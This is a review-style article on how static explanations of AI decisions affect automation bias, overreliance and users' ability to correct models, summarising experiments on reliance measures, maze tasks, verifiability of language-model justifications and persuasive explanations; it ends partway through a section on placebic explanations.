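# How Static Explanations of AI Decisions Affect Automation Bias and Users' Ability to Correct Models

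## Static explanations, automation bias and how reliance is measured

AI systems often advise a person who then makes the decision. For example, a bank's software estimates a house's sale price, and a loan officer decides how much to lend against it. The models behind such estimates are usually too complicated for anyone to interpret directly, so developers attach an explanation of why the system gave its output. The field that designs and tests these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most of its explanations are static, meaning that users can read them but cannot question them or use them to change the model.

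Researchers disagree about how static explanations affect users. Some expect users to catch more of the system's errors, because a bad reason is easier to spot than a bad number. Others think an explanation mainly makes the output more persuasive, including when the output is wrong. Another objection is that users who spot an error can't fix its source. Experiments on these questions use several kinds of explanation and many ways of measuring reliance, and the differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement.

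### What an explanation can look like

Suppose the bank's system puts a three-bedroom house at $420,000. A feature attribution splits that figure among the facts the system had about the house. It might start from the town's average price of $350,000, add $60,000 for floor area and $25,000 for the garden, and subtract $15,000 for a busy road. For text or images, this kind of explanation usually appears as highlighting. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) showed people hotel reviews that might be fake and highlighted the words that most influenced the system's verdict. They computed the highlights with LIME, a common method that slightly alters an input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

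An explanation by similar examples would show three nearby houses that sold for $405,000, $418,000 and $431,000, and leave the comparison to the reader. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area is above 120 square metres or whether the station is within a kilometre. Each path through the questions ends in a price.

Language models have added two forms of explanation in prose. A rationale gives reasons for the answer. For a house price estimate, the reasons might be that the house is larger than most on its street and has a garden, though traffic noise lowers the price. A reasoning trace is the text the model generates before its answer. It may be pages long and include comparable sales, trial figures per square metre and abandoned calculations.

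None of these forms guarantees faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. In some systems, a decision tree is the model itself, so following a path through it leads to the model's actual estimate. In others, the tree is a surrogate, which Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe as an approximate, more readable model that developers infer by observing which outputs the original gives for which inputs. A surrogate tree may match the original's estimates for nineteen houses and differ on the twentieth. Rationales can also be unfaithful, since a language model can write a sensible paragraph about gardens regardless of what determined the estimate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out in their review of 22 experiments that a right prediction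 can come with a wrong explanation, and a wrong prediction with a right one.

Explanations also differ in scope. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy calls an explanation local if it accounts for an individual output and global if it accounts for the model as a whole. The $60,000 for floor area is a local explanation, while a chart showing that floor area outweighs every other input across all houses would be global. A decision tree can serve as both, because the whole tree describes the model and a single path describes one estimate. A loan officer checking one estimate for errors wants to know whether $420,000 is right for that house, but an auditor may want to know whether the system undervalues an entire district, which no single attribution will show.

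### Reading, exploring and editing

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) say in *X-SYS* that much of the earlier work showed users static displays: heatmaps over images, examples, and summaries of the concepts a model had learned. Their working definition of an interactive explanation is one where the user's actions can change which model or explanation is shown for comparison or testing. A slider that removes the garden from the house and shows the new estimate would qualify, although it leaves the model unchanged.

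An editable explanation lets users change the model by changing the explanation. For example, if a loan officer adds a question about flooding to the decision tree, the system then prices flood-prone houses differently. CoExplain, a decision-tree editor, works this way.

The literature often groups exploring a system with editing it. Schwalbe and Finzel count a system as interactive if the user can either explore its workings step by step or adapt it. Labarta and colleagues treat interactivity as closely related to "scrutability", which covers both questioning a system and correcting it. But a user may be able to explore a system without being able to edit it, or the reverse. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 studies, describes static displays as still predominant, despite growing interest in interactive designs.

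### Two meanings of "correcting" the AI

Say the loan officer knows that the cellar floods every winter. The system has no data on cellars, which an attentive reader could infer because the attribution includes nothing about water. The officer overrides the system's valuation of $420,000, changing it to $380,000. The override corrects that valuation but doesn't change the model, so when the system values the house next door a month later, it overvalues that one too, even though its cellar has the same problem.

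Model correction means changing the system so that it behaves differently in later cases. Schwalbe and Finzel call the property that allows this correctability, and they mention that people can relabel the data the model learns from or change the model by constraining the learning process. Either method affects far more cases than an override, and so does any mistake made in using it. If the officer is wrong about the cellar, an override makes only one valuation wrong, whereas a rule based on the same mistake affects every valuation it applies to.

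Research on reliance has concentrated on overrides. Raees and Papangelis list users' ability to manipulate, contest or change the AI's assistance as under-explored. The standard measures score what a person did with each output, so someone who saw exactly what was wrong with the model and could have repaired it gets the same score as someone who overrode the output on a hunch.

### Automation bias

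Concern that people follow machines too readily is older than explainable AI and took shape in aviation. Flight computers had begun to calculate fuel-efficient paths, diagnose faults and recommend actions, and psychologists working with NASA found that these aids could cut short the decision-making of even very experienced people. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term automation bias for errors people make when they use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Later writers mostly use it for the tendency behind those errors, which is to favour automated advice over other information even when the other information is correct.

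A person makes an error of omission by failing to notice a problem that the aid did not flag, and an error of commission by following a wrong directive, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The loan officer would make an error of omission if the bank's system failed to flag the property as unusual and the officer skipped past the photograph with a waterline on the cellar wall. The officer would make an error of commission by lending on the $420,000 valuation when a surveyor's letter in the file puts the house at $380,000.

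In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students at a simulated flight task. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. One student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

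Simple faith in the machine does not explain this, because the students underrated the aid, putting its reliability at between 81% and 82% when it was 94%. They also gave more correct responses than the unaided group, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. An aid can raise a person's total score while causing errors that the person would not otherwise have made.

Effort seems to play a part in automation bias. In two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though people who feel accountable may also differ in other ways. Researchers have since looked for automation bias in other kinds of work, including reading mammograms, and the idea has entered policy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research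 centre CSET, treats the bias as a threat to meaningful human control of AI systems and looks for its causes in users, technical design and organisations.

Studies of AI advice more often use the term overreliance, which means accepting AI advice that is wrong, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one possible cause. A first-time buyer who knows nothing about the area and accepts an AI's incorrect estimate of $420,000 has over-relied, but had no better information to ignore. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, and the AI is more accurate than the person on average, the person does best by following it every time. Some overreliance is then unavoidable. Asking people to sort good advice from bad makes sense only where at least some of the errors are systematic.

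Skitka could speak of bias with some confidence because the students had accurate gauges in front of them. If participants have only the AI's output, its explanation and their own judgement, an experiment can show overreliance but provides much less evidence of the cause. Even in the flight task, it was unclear whether people failed to look at the other instruments or looked and then discounted what they saw. Skitka ran a further series of scenario studies to distinguish between these possibilities.

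### Measures of reliance

The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance usually means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case.

Reliance can mostly be measured with two rates. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) define agreement with correct AI predictions as how often participants chose the AI's answer when it was right. They define the error recovery rate as how often participants chose the correct solution when the AI was wrong. They also kept the AI's accuracy at 60% under every display by giving each participant ten problems, six of which the AI had solved. Otherwise, a display that happened to come with more accurate advice would have looked better than it was.

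To recover from an AI error, a participant must reject the AI's wrong answer and choose the right one. Cohen and colleagues used problems with several possible answers, so a participant could reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the rates of overreliance and error recovery add up to 100%.

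Both rates have a blind spot. A loan officer who ends up agreeing with a right estimate may have weighed the advice well, or may have had the same figure in mind before seeing it. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues have participants answer alone, then show them the advice, then let them revise. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice coincide, since nobody can say who relied on whom in those, and they compute two ratios from what remains:

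- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the user started wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the user started right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

A display that made users follow all advice would push RAIR to 100% and RSR to 0%, and one that made them ignore all advice would do the opposite. In the hotel-review experiment, which had 199 participants after one exclusion, highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within what chance could produce. The highlights apparently helped people accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected, but had no measurable effect on their resistance to bad advice.

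*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a sharper trade-off between RAIR and RSR. Explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations did, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Researchers who computed only one of these measures would therefore recommend for or against examples depending on which one they chose.

Schemmer's group concedes that measuring these ratios changes the task, because users must first answer without the advice. People may then stick to their first answer, and some evidence suggests that they over-rely less than people who see the advice immediately. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study the setup they consider more common in practice, where users see the case and the advice together. They sort decisions by whether the user followed or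 overrode the advice and whether the advice was right. However, Raees and Papangelis found the answer-first design in 20 of their 22 studies, so much of the evidence on reliance describes people who had already given an answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay participants, mostly crowd workers recruited online.

### One hundred cases

In a yes-or-no version of the house-price example, the AI predicts whether each of 100 houses will sell for more than the asking price, and it is right 60 times. One group of users sees its answers with explanation display A, and another sees the same answers with display B.

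| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 60) | 50 | 58 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 40) | 20 | 12 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Agreement with right outputs | 83% | 97% |
| Error recovery | 50% | 30% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 70% |

Final accuracy is the same for both displays, since 50 + 20 and 58 + 12 both equal 70. But users of display A accept 20 of the 40 wrong outputs, while users of display B accept 28. Reporting accuracy alone would hide this difference.

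Comparing the team with its members does not distinguish the two displays either. Suppose that users answering alone would have been right about 35 of the 60 houses on which the AI is right and 25 of the 40 on which it is wrong, or 60% overall, and that nobody abandons an answer that the AI confirms. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for teams that outscore both the person alone and the AI alone. Teams score 70% with either display, while the person and the AI each score 60% alone, so both displays meet this standard.

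The starting answers show what each display did. With display A, users switch to 15 of the 25 right outputs that contradict their starting answers (RAIR 60%) and reject 20 of the 25 wrong ones (RSR 80%). With display B, they switch to 23 of the right outputs (RAIR 92%) and reject 12 of the wrong ones (RSR 48%). Users therefore abandon a right answer after seeing the advice 5 times with display A and 13 times with display B. Each group also accepts 15 wrong outputs that match its members' starting answers, and it would be odd to blame the explanation for those.

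*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out further measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI, here 70% for A and 86% for B. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer, here 40% for A and 72% for B. Both are higher for B because users follow the AI more often with it, but neither separates following right advice from following wrong advice. Accuracy after initial disagreement is 70% for both displays, so it does not reveal the difference between them.

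Even the more refined summaries can give different answers about which display is better. Schoeffer and colleagues compare a group's accuracy with the best and worst it could have achieved given how often it accepted the AI's output. Users of A accepted 70 outputs and could have scored from 30% to 90%, so their 70% lies two thirds of the way up the range. Users of B accepted 86 and could have scored from 46% to 74%, so their 70% lies about six sevenths of the way up. They overrode the AI only 14 times, and 12 of those overrides were right. B is therefore better by this measure. Another measure is how much more accurate each group was than people who accept the same number of outputs at random. Random acceptance would give 54% at A's rate and 57% at B's, so A is better by this measure, because its users gained 16 points by telling right outputs from wrong ones and B's users gained 13.

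*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the underlying distinction into its definitions by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they tell one case from another. People can lose out through either, and the size of the loss depends on the stakes. If accepting an error means a bad loan and needlessly rejecting an output means an hour of a surveyor's time, the bank should want display A.

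Real experiments show the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants did not catch more errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference too small to separate from chance. Accuracy is still the most common measure, reported by 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, while 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. The reviewers had already excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the imbalance is presumably worse across the wider literature.

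### Why trust ratings do not settle it

Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and a person can have either without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. Someone else may generally trust an adviser but decide that a particular recommendation is a mistake. Schoeffer and colleagues hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

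Questionnaires can miss changes in how people use AI advice. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though highlighting increased people's use of correct advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' stated reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations and found a moderate correlation of .425. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, which would make it a poor basis for judging a display.

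Tests of understanding have a similar problem. In forward simulation, the user sees a new house and predicts the system's estimate. A loan officer who predicts these estimates well has learned how the model behaves, including its errors, but might still accept those errors.

Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, because following it more often can be good or bad depending on when they do it. Among the hotel-review participants, those with more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they were more likely to accept correct advice but also more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. A display that raised trust in the same way could leave accuracy unchanged, as in the move from display A to display B. Neither team accuracy nor stated trust can therefore show whether an explanation helped. Researchers need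 to measure separately how people responded to the AI's correct and incorrect outputs.

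## The view that explanations help people catch AI errors

Suppose the bank's system again values a house at $420,000, and the attribution includes $25,000 for a garden. The loan officer's photograph of the plot shows a paved yard. The total looks plausible, but the officer can find the mistake by glancing at the attribution. Researchers who expect explanations to reduce overreliance have cases like this in mind.

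At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. When an AI gives a wrong answer, its explanation often contains a visible mistake.
2. The user knows enough to recognise that mistake.
3. Checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task without it.
4. The right answer matters enough to the user to justify that effort.

If all four premises hold, users will read the explanation, notice the mistake and reject the answer. They don't have to trust the system or know how its model works. But the argument fails if any premise is false. In the flooded cellar case, every entry in the attribution could be accurate and the valuation would still be too high, because the system has no data on cellars.

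### Relying, checking or doing the task alone

Most early experiments found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Many researchers blamed this on habits of mind that users can't easily resist, such as anchoring on the first answer they see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, doubted that overreliance was inevitable, since people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss, for example. They proposed that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between relying on the AI, checking its answer and doing the task alone. In their account, as in behavioural economics, people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain.

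In a made-up example, a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80% of the time. Relying on the AI takes no effort, so it yields 8 points on average. Checking its answers raises accuracy to 95% but takes 2 points of effort, for a net of 7.5, so people rely on the AI. If a better explanation cuts that effort to 1 point, checking yields 8.5, and people check. Doing the task alone, with 85% accuracy and 4 points of effort, yields only 4.5.

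In this example, checking is worthwhile if the effort is equivalent to less than 1.5 points, which is the 15-percentage-point gain in accuracy multiplied by the value of a right answer. Doubling the value of a right answer would raise that limit to 3 points, so people would check even with the worse explanation. If the AI's own accuracy rose to 90%, the limit would fall to 0.5 points, and people would stop checking even with the better explanation. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may therefore have made a sensible choice not to check.

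An explanation affects this choice only if it saves effort. It doesn't if people can easily check the answer by doing the task themselves, or if the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought many earlier experiments had one of these problems. In one experiment, participants estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed calories by ingredient, which were about as hard to judge as the total.

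### Five maze experiments

The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 online crowd workers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Explanations showed the AI's route to its suggested exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the test, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

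The first experiment, with 340 participants, used easy, medium and hard mazes, measuring 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Half the participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and half saw only its suggested exit. On easy mazes the drawn route made no detectable difference, since hardly anyone followed a wrong suggestion. On medium mazes it seemed to reduce overreliance, but the difference could have been chance. On hard mazes the reduction was large. Coefficients in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), the group's earlier report of the experiment, imply that a typical participant followed about 67% of wrong suggestions on hard mazes without the route and about 27% with it. The route also raised overall accuracy on those mazes.

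The second experiment varied the difficulty of the explanation. Another 170 people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied on the AI much more than people who had seen the drawn route, and about as much as people who had seen no explanation. The researchers took the drawn-route results from the first experiment instead of assigning people to the two displays at random, which weakens the comparison.

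In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make errors on hard mazes as obvious as possible. The drawn route stopped where it hit a wall for 16 new participants, and turned blue from that point on for another 15. Overreliance with the blue route was 0%, but each person saw only three wrong suggestions, so that figure comes from about 45 decisions and the true rate could be several per cent. A more basic problem is that software can change the line's colour at a wall only if it can detect the wall, and a system that can do that has no need to suggest that exit.

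In the fourth experiment, 114 participants solved hard mazes, earning one cent for each right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the pay was higher, and the drawn route again reduced overreliance.

The table gives the effects as odds ratios, converted from the published estimates. A ratio of 5.7 means the odds of following a wrong suggestion were 5.7 times as high in the first condition as in the second, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

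| Experiment | Mazes | Conditions compared | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | No explanation vs drawn route | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| 1 | Medium | No explanation vs drawn route | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| 1 | Hard | No explanation vs drawn route | 5.7 (2.4 to 15.8) |
| 2 | Medium | Written directions vs drawn route | 5.1 (1.7 to 16.1) |
| 2 | Hard | Written directions vs drawn route | 5.1 (2.0 to 13.1) |
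| 3 | Hard | No explanation vs route that stops at the wall | 28 (3.7 to 213) |
| 4 | Hard | One cent vs 50 cents | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| 4 | Hard | No explanation vs drawn route | 11.8 (5.6 to 28.8) |

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Each of its 76 participants chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits, then rose when a participant refused it and fell when they accepted. After five rounds, the gap between the two payments showed how much the explanation was worth to that person. The drawn route was worth about 27 credits on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. In a separate group, who solved only medium mazes, it was worth about 25 credits, compared with 7 for written directions. These sums are tiny, since 100 credits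 were worth ten cents at most, but they fit the cost-benefit account, because someone who planned to follow the AI blindly would have no reason to pay for its route.

### How far a maze stands for other tasks

In these experiments, the researchers guaranteed that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. They used what they called "perfect" explanations so that poor ones would not confuse the results. They acknowledge that real systems do not provide perfect explanations. The experiments are therefore good evidence about effort and motivation, but they can't show how often a real AI's errors are visible in its explanations.

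Mazes also make mistakes unusually easy to recognise. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and the maze contains everything needed to check the answer. But a loan officer who sees "$60,000 for floor area" can't tell from the attribution whether that figure is right. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. A bigger maze takes more effort but still has one clear solution, whereas a hard medical image may take no longer to examine than an easy one and still leave several diagnoses plausible. In their experiment on the second kind of difficulty, highlighting reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

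Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a more realistic task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text, and the researchers made the task harder by using five paragraphs instead of one. They registered their hypotheses for two studies in advance but ended both early because any effects looked small. They suggest that highlighting saved little effort because skimming five paragraphs for a keyword is easy. That is plausible, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. But the researchers proposed this only after seeing the results, and they explain other groups' null results in the same way.

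The account would be easier to test if researchers measured the effort of checking an explanation separately, before looking at reliance. Otherwise, whenever an explanation fails to reduce overreliance, someone can say that it took too much effort to check. The credits method from the fifth experiment could help measure that effort.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* criticises the maze work for measuring only overreliance and for not recording what each person would have answered without the AI.

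Effort also depends on working conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to read feature-based explanations for individual patients and instead asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that few existing explanations would save such users much work, and that "maybe we need to build some" that would.

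### Explanations that let users verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. They use "help" to mean that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld compare the route drawn through a maze to a type of problem in computer science where finding a solution is slow but checking one is quick. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each border once. When an explanation makes an AI's answer this easy to check, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations let users tell for certain when it is right. A person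 who is 80% accurate alone could accept the AI's right answers and label the remaining images unaided, reaching 82% accuracy. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

An explanation may also allow only partial verification. A route through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning is bad, but not which exit is right, so the user still has to solve the maze. If the task were instead to find which of three exits has the shortest route from the start, Fok and Weld expect that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because the user would know nothing about the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each of the three would show the user which exit is right.

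Highlighting text can let users verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can confirm the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user learns what influenced the classification but not whether it is correct. In Fok and Weld's example, the review ends by calling the film terrible.

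In the film review example, the AI gave a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Fok and Weld think this happens often enough that visibly wrong reasons are rare. An AI also sometimes gives a bad reason for a right answer. A user who spots the bad reason may then reject the answer, and even a more careful user has to do the task from scratch. In other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a house will sell above its asking price, no explanation could verify the answer, because the outcome depends partly on things nobody can observe.

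On this view, faithfulness matters less when a user is checking a single decision. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be completely faithful but useless for checking an answer. If the AI guessed an answer and then constructed a proof of it, the user could still check the proof, even though it would be unfaithful. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for faults in the model, or to a user learning over time where the model tends to fail.

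As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five cases where it did, the human-AI team outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, teams that saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations did too. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, leaving three with static ones, including the maze experiments.

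### Do language models' justifications reveal their errors?

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, so it matters whether readers can tell a justification for a right answer from one for a wrong answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups:

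- wrong answers that the rater accepted
- wrong answers that the rater rejected
- right answers that the rater accepted
- right answers that the rater rejected

Raters then judge the answers with the justification in view. The score is the average of the shares they judge correctly in each group:

v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. But on this measure, that rater scores 100% on the two groups of right answers and 0% on the two groups of wrong ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing.

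In one study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. With 152 judgements in each condition, the difference is only four judgements. There is no sign that the justifications helped, and the study is too small to show that they did harm. The result fits the cost-benefit account, since the students could already judge most of the answers without help.

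For their larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters because these agreed moderately well with the students. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Training could also make wrong answers harder to catch. Before one model, Tulu3.1-8B, was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, raters who read its justifications for grade-school arithmetic caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had missed without the justifications. After that training, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, but if the trend continues, the visible mistakes that the argument depends on will become rarer as models improve.

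Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting the justifications. Using simpler language or numbered steps did not reliably help, and on the arithmetic problems it lowered every model's score. Adding new information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with several alternative solutions and rewrote it to point out where they differed, raising scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, raising scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

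This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where a clearer display of the same route sharply reduced overreliance. But people could always find the mistake in the mazes, and a clearer display made it easier to see. Rewording a justification can't reveal a mistake if nothing in the text points to it. The raters were also language models, which don't get tired or bored, so these tests can't show whether simpler wording would persuade a busy person to check.

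Experiments also suggest that people benefit from material they can use to check an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a PDF. Those who also saw relevant passages retrieved from the PDF worked more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy, and relied on the AI less than those who had only the PDF. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a large preregistered experiment on answers from language models. Participants over-relied less when the answers cited sources, or when wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. But explanations on their own made participants more likely to accept both wrong and right answers.

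## The view that explanations persuade people to accept AI errors

The entries in the house-price attribution had to add up to $420,000, because the method divides up whatever figure the model produces. If the model had valued the same house at $500,000, the entries would have added up to $500,000 and looked just as orderly. A language model asked to justify an answer is even less constrained, since it can leave out anything that counts against it.

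Researchers who think explanations mainly persuade argue that if an explanation is designed to support the output, the reasons given for wrong outputs will look about as good as the reasons given for right ones, and reading them will make users more willing to accept both kinds of output. This can happen even when users are careful. A loan officer who closely reads a good case for a wrong valuation may end up more convinced than a colleague who skipped it.

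Explanations for wrong answers are easy to produce. For an experiment on factual questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, and got paragraphs that resembled its usual replies.

### Telling persuasion from information

An explanation that only persuades raises acceptance of right and wrong outputs by the same amount, while an informative one widens the gap between the two acceptance rates. For example, users might accept 70% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones without an explanation. An explanation that raises those rates to 80% and 60% has only persuaded them, while one that changes them to 75% and 45% has helped them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

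In a yes-or-no task, the effect of pure persuasion on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI's accuracy is p, and acceptance of all its outputs rises by d percentage points, users gain p × d points on the right outputs and lose (1 − p) × d on the wrong ones:

change in accuracy = d(2p − 1)

When the AI is right 90% of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance of correct and incorrect answers alike adds 8 points to users' accuracy. A display can therefore improve people's decisions overall while worsening overreliance. Several of the experiments below hold the AI's accuracy at 50%, where accepting more answers does not by itself improve accuracy.

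### Why supporting reasons might persuade

Researchers have suggested several ways a supporting explanation could lead to overreliance, but have tested few of them. Users may take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them treated its supporting details as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer. In the main experiment, 28 of 308 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation. If users take a missing explanation as a warning, they are probably reassured when the AI gives one, whatever it contains.

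Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea most directly in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people online whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw a chart of the features behind the verdict. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data to make it wrong half the time. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

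People who found the reasoning clearer rated the AI as more competent and gave it more of the responsibility. Both ratings were associated with abandoning more right answers for wrong advice. When both ratings were held constant, however, people who found the reasoning clearer made fewer of these switches. The researchers conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also makes them trust the system and feel less responsible for the result. The effect on responsibility fits the finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who felt accountable checked their automation more often.

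But the researchers randomised only the chart, so the other links in the chain are correlations. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the task, and having followed the AI several times may have led them to rate it as more competent. The correlation between the chart and wrong switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that trust and overreliance are correlated, but much weaker evidence that explanations cause either.

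People may also accept AI errors because they anchor on the AI's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) raises this as a weakness of its own design, which showed participants the AI's answer and highlights before they had thought about the case. The study did not vary this order, so it could not test for anchoring. Anchoring alone also can't explain why adding an explanation would make people accept more errors, because people can anchor on a bare answer too. The explanation would have to strengthen the anchoring.

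Kim and colleagues suspect that explanations persuade people because they are written fluently, but they didn't vary fluency to test this. They did ask participants to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included no sources, participants rated explanations for right and wrong answers almost the same, at 5.52 and 5.51 on average.

### Empty explanations and the feeling of having understood

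People may also stop checking because an explanation makes them feel they understand. Participants in the same experiment said they would ask a follow-up question about 65% of wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, compared with 28% of those that came with an explanation.

Researchers can isolate this feeling by giving people "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested them on 189 people learning when to start drawing US Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised by choosing a starting age for each of ten made-up people. They then saw the best age with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one, depending on their group. For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The useful one was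 that the person has a long lifespan, so filing later will increase the monthly payments. All three groups then took a ten-case test without help.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

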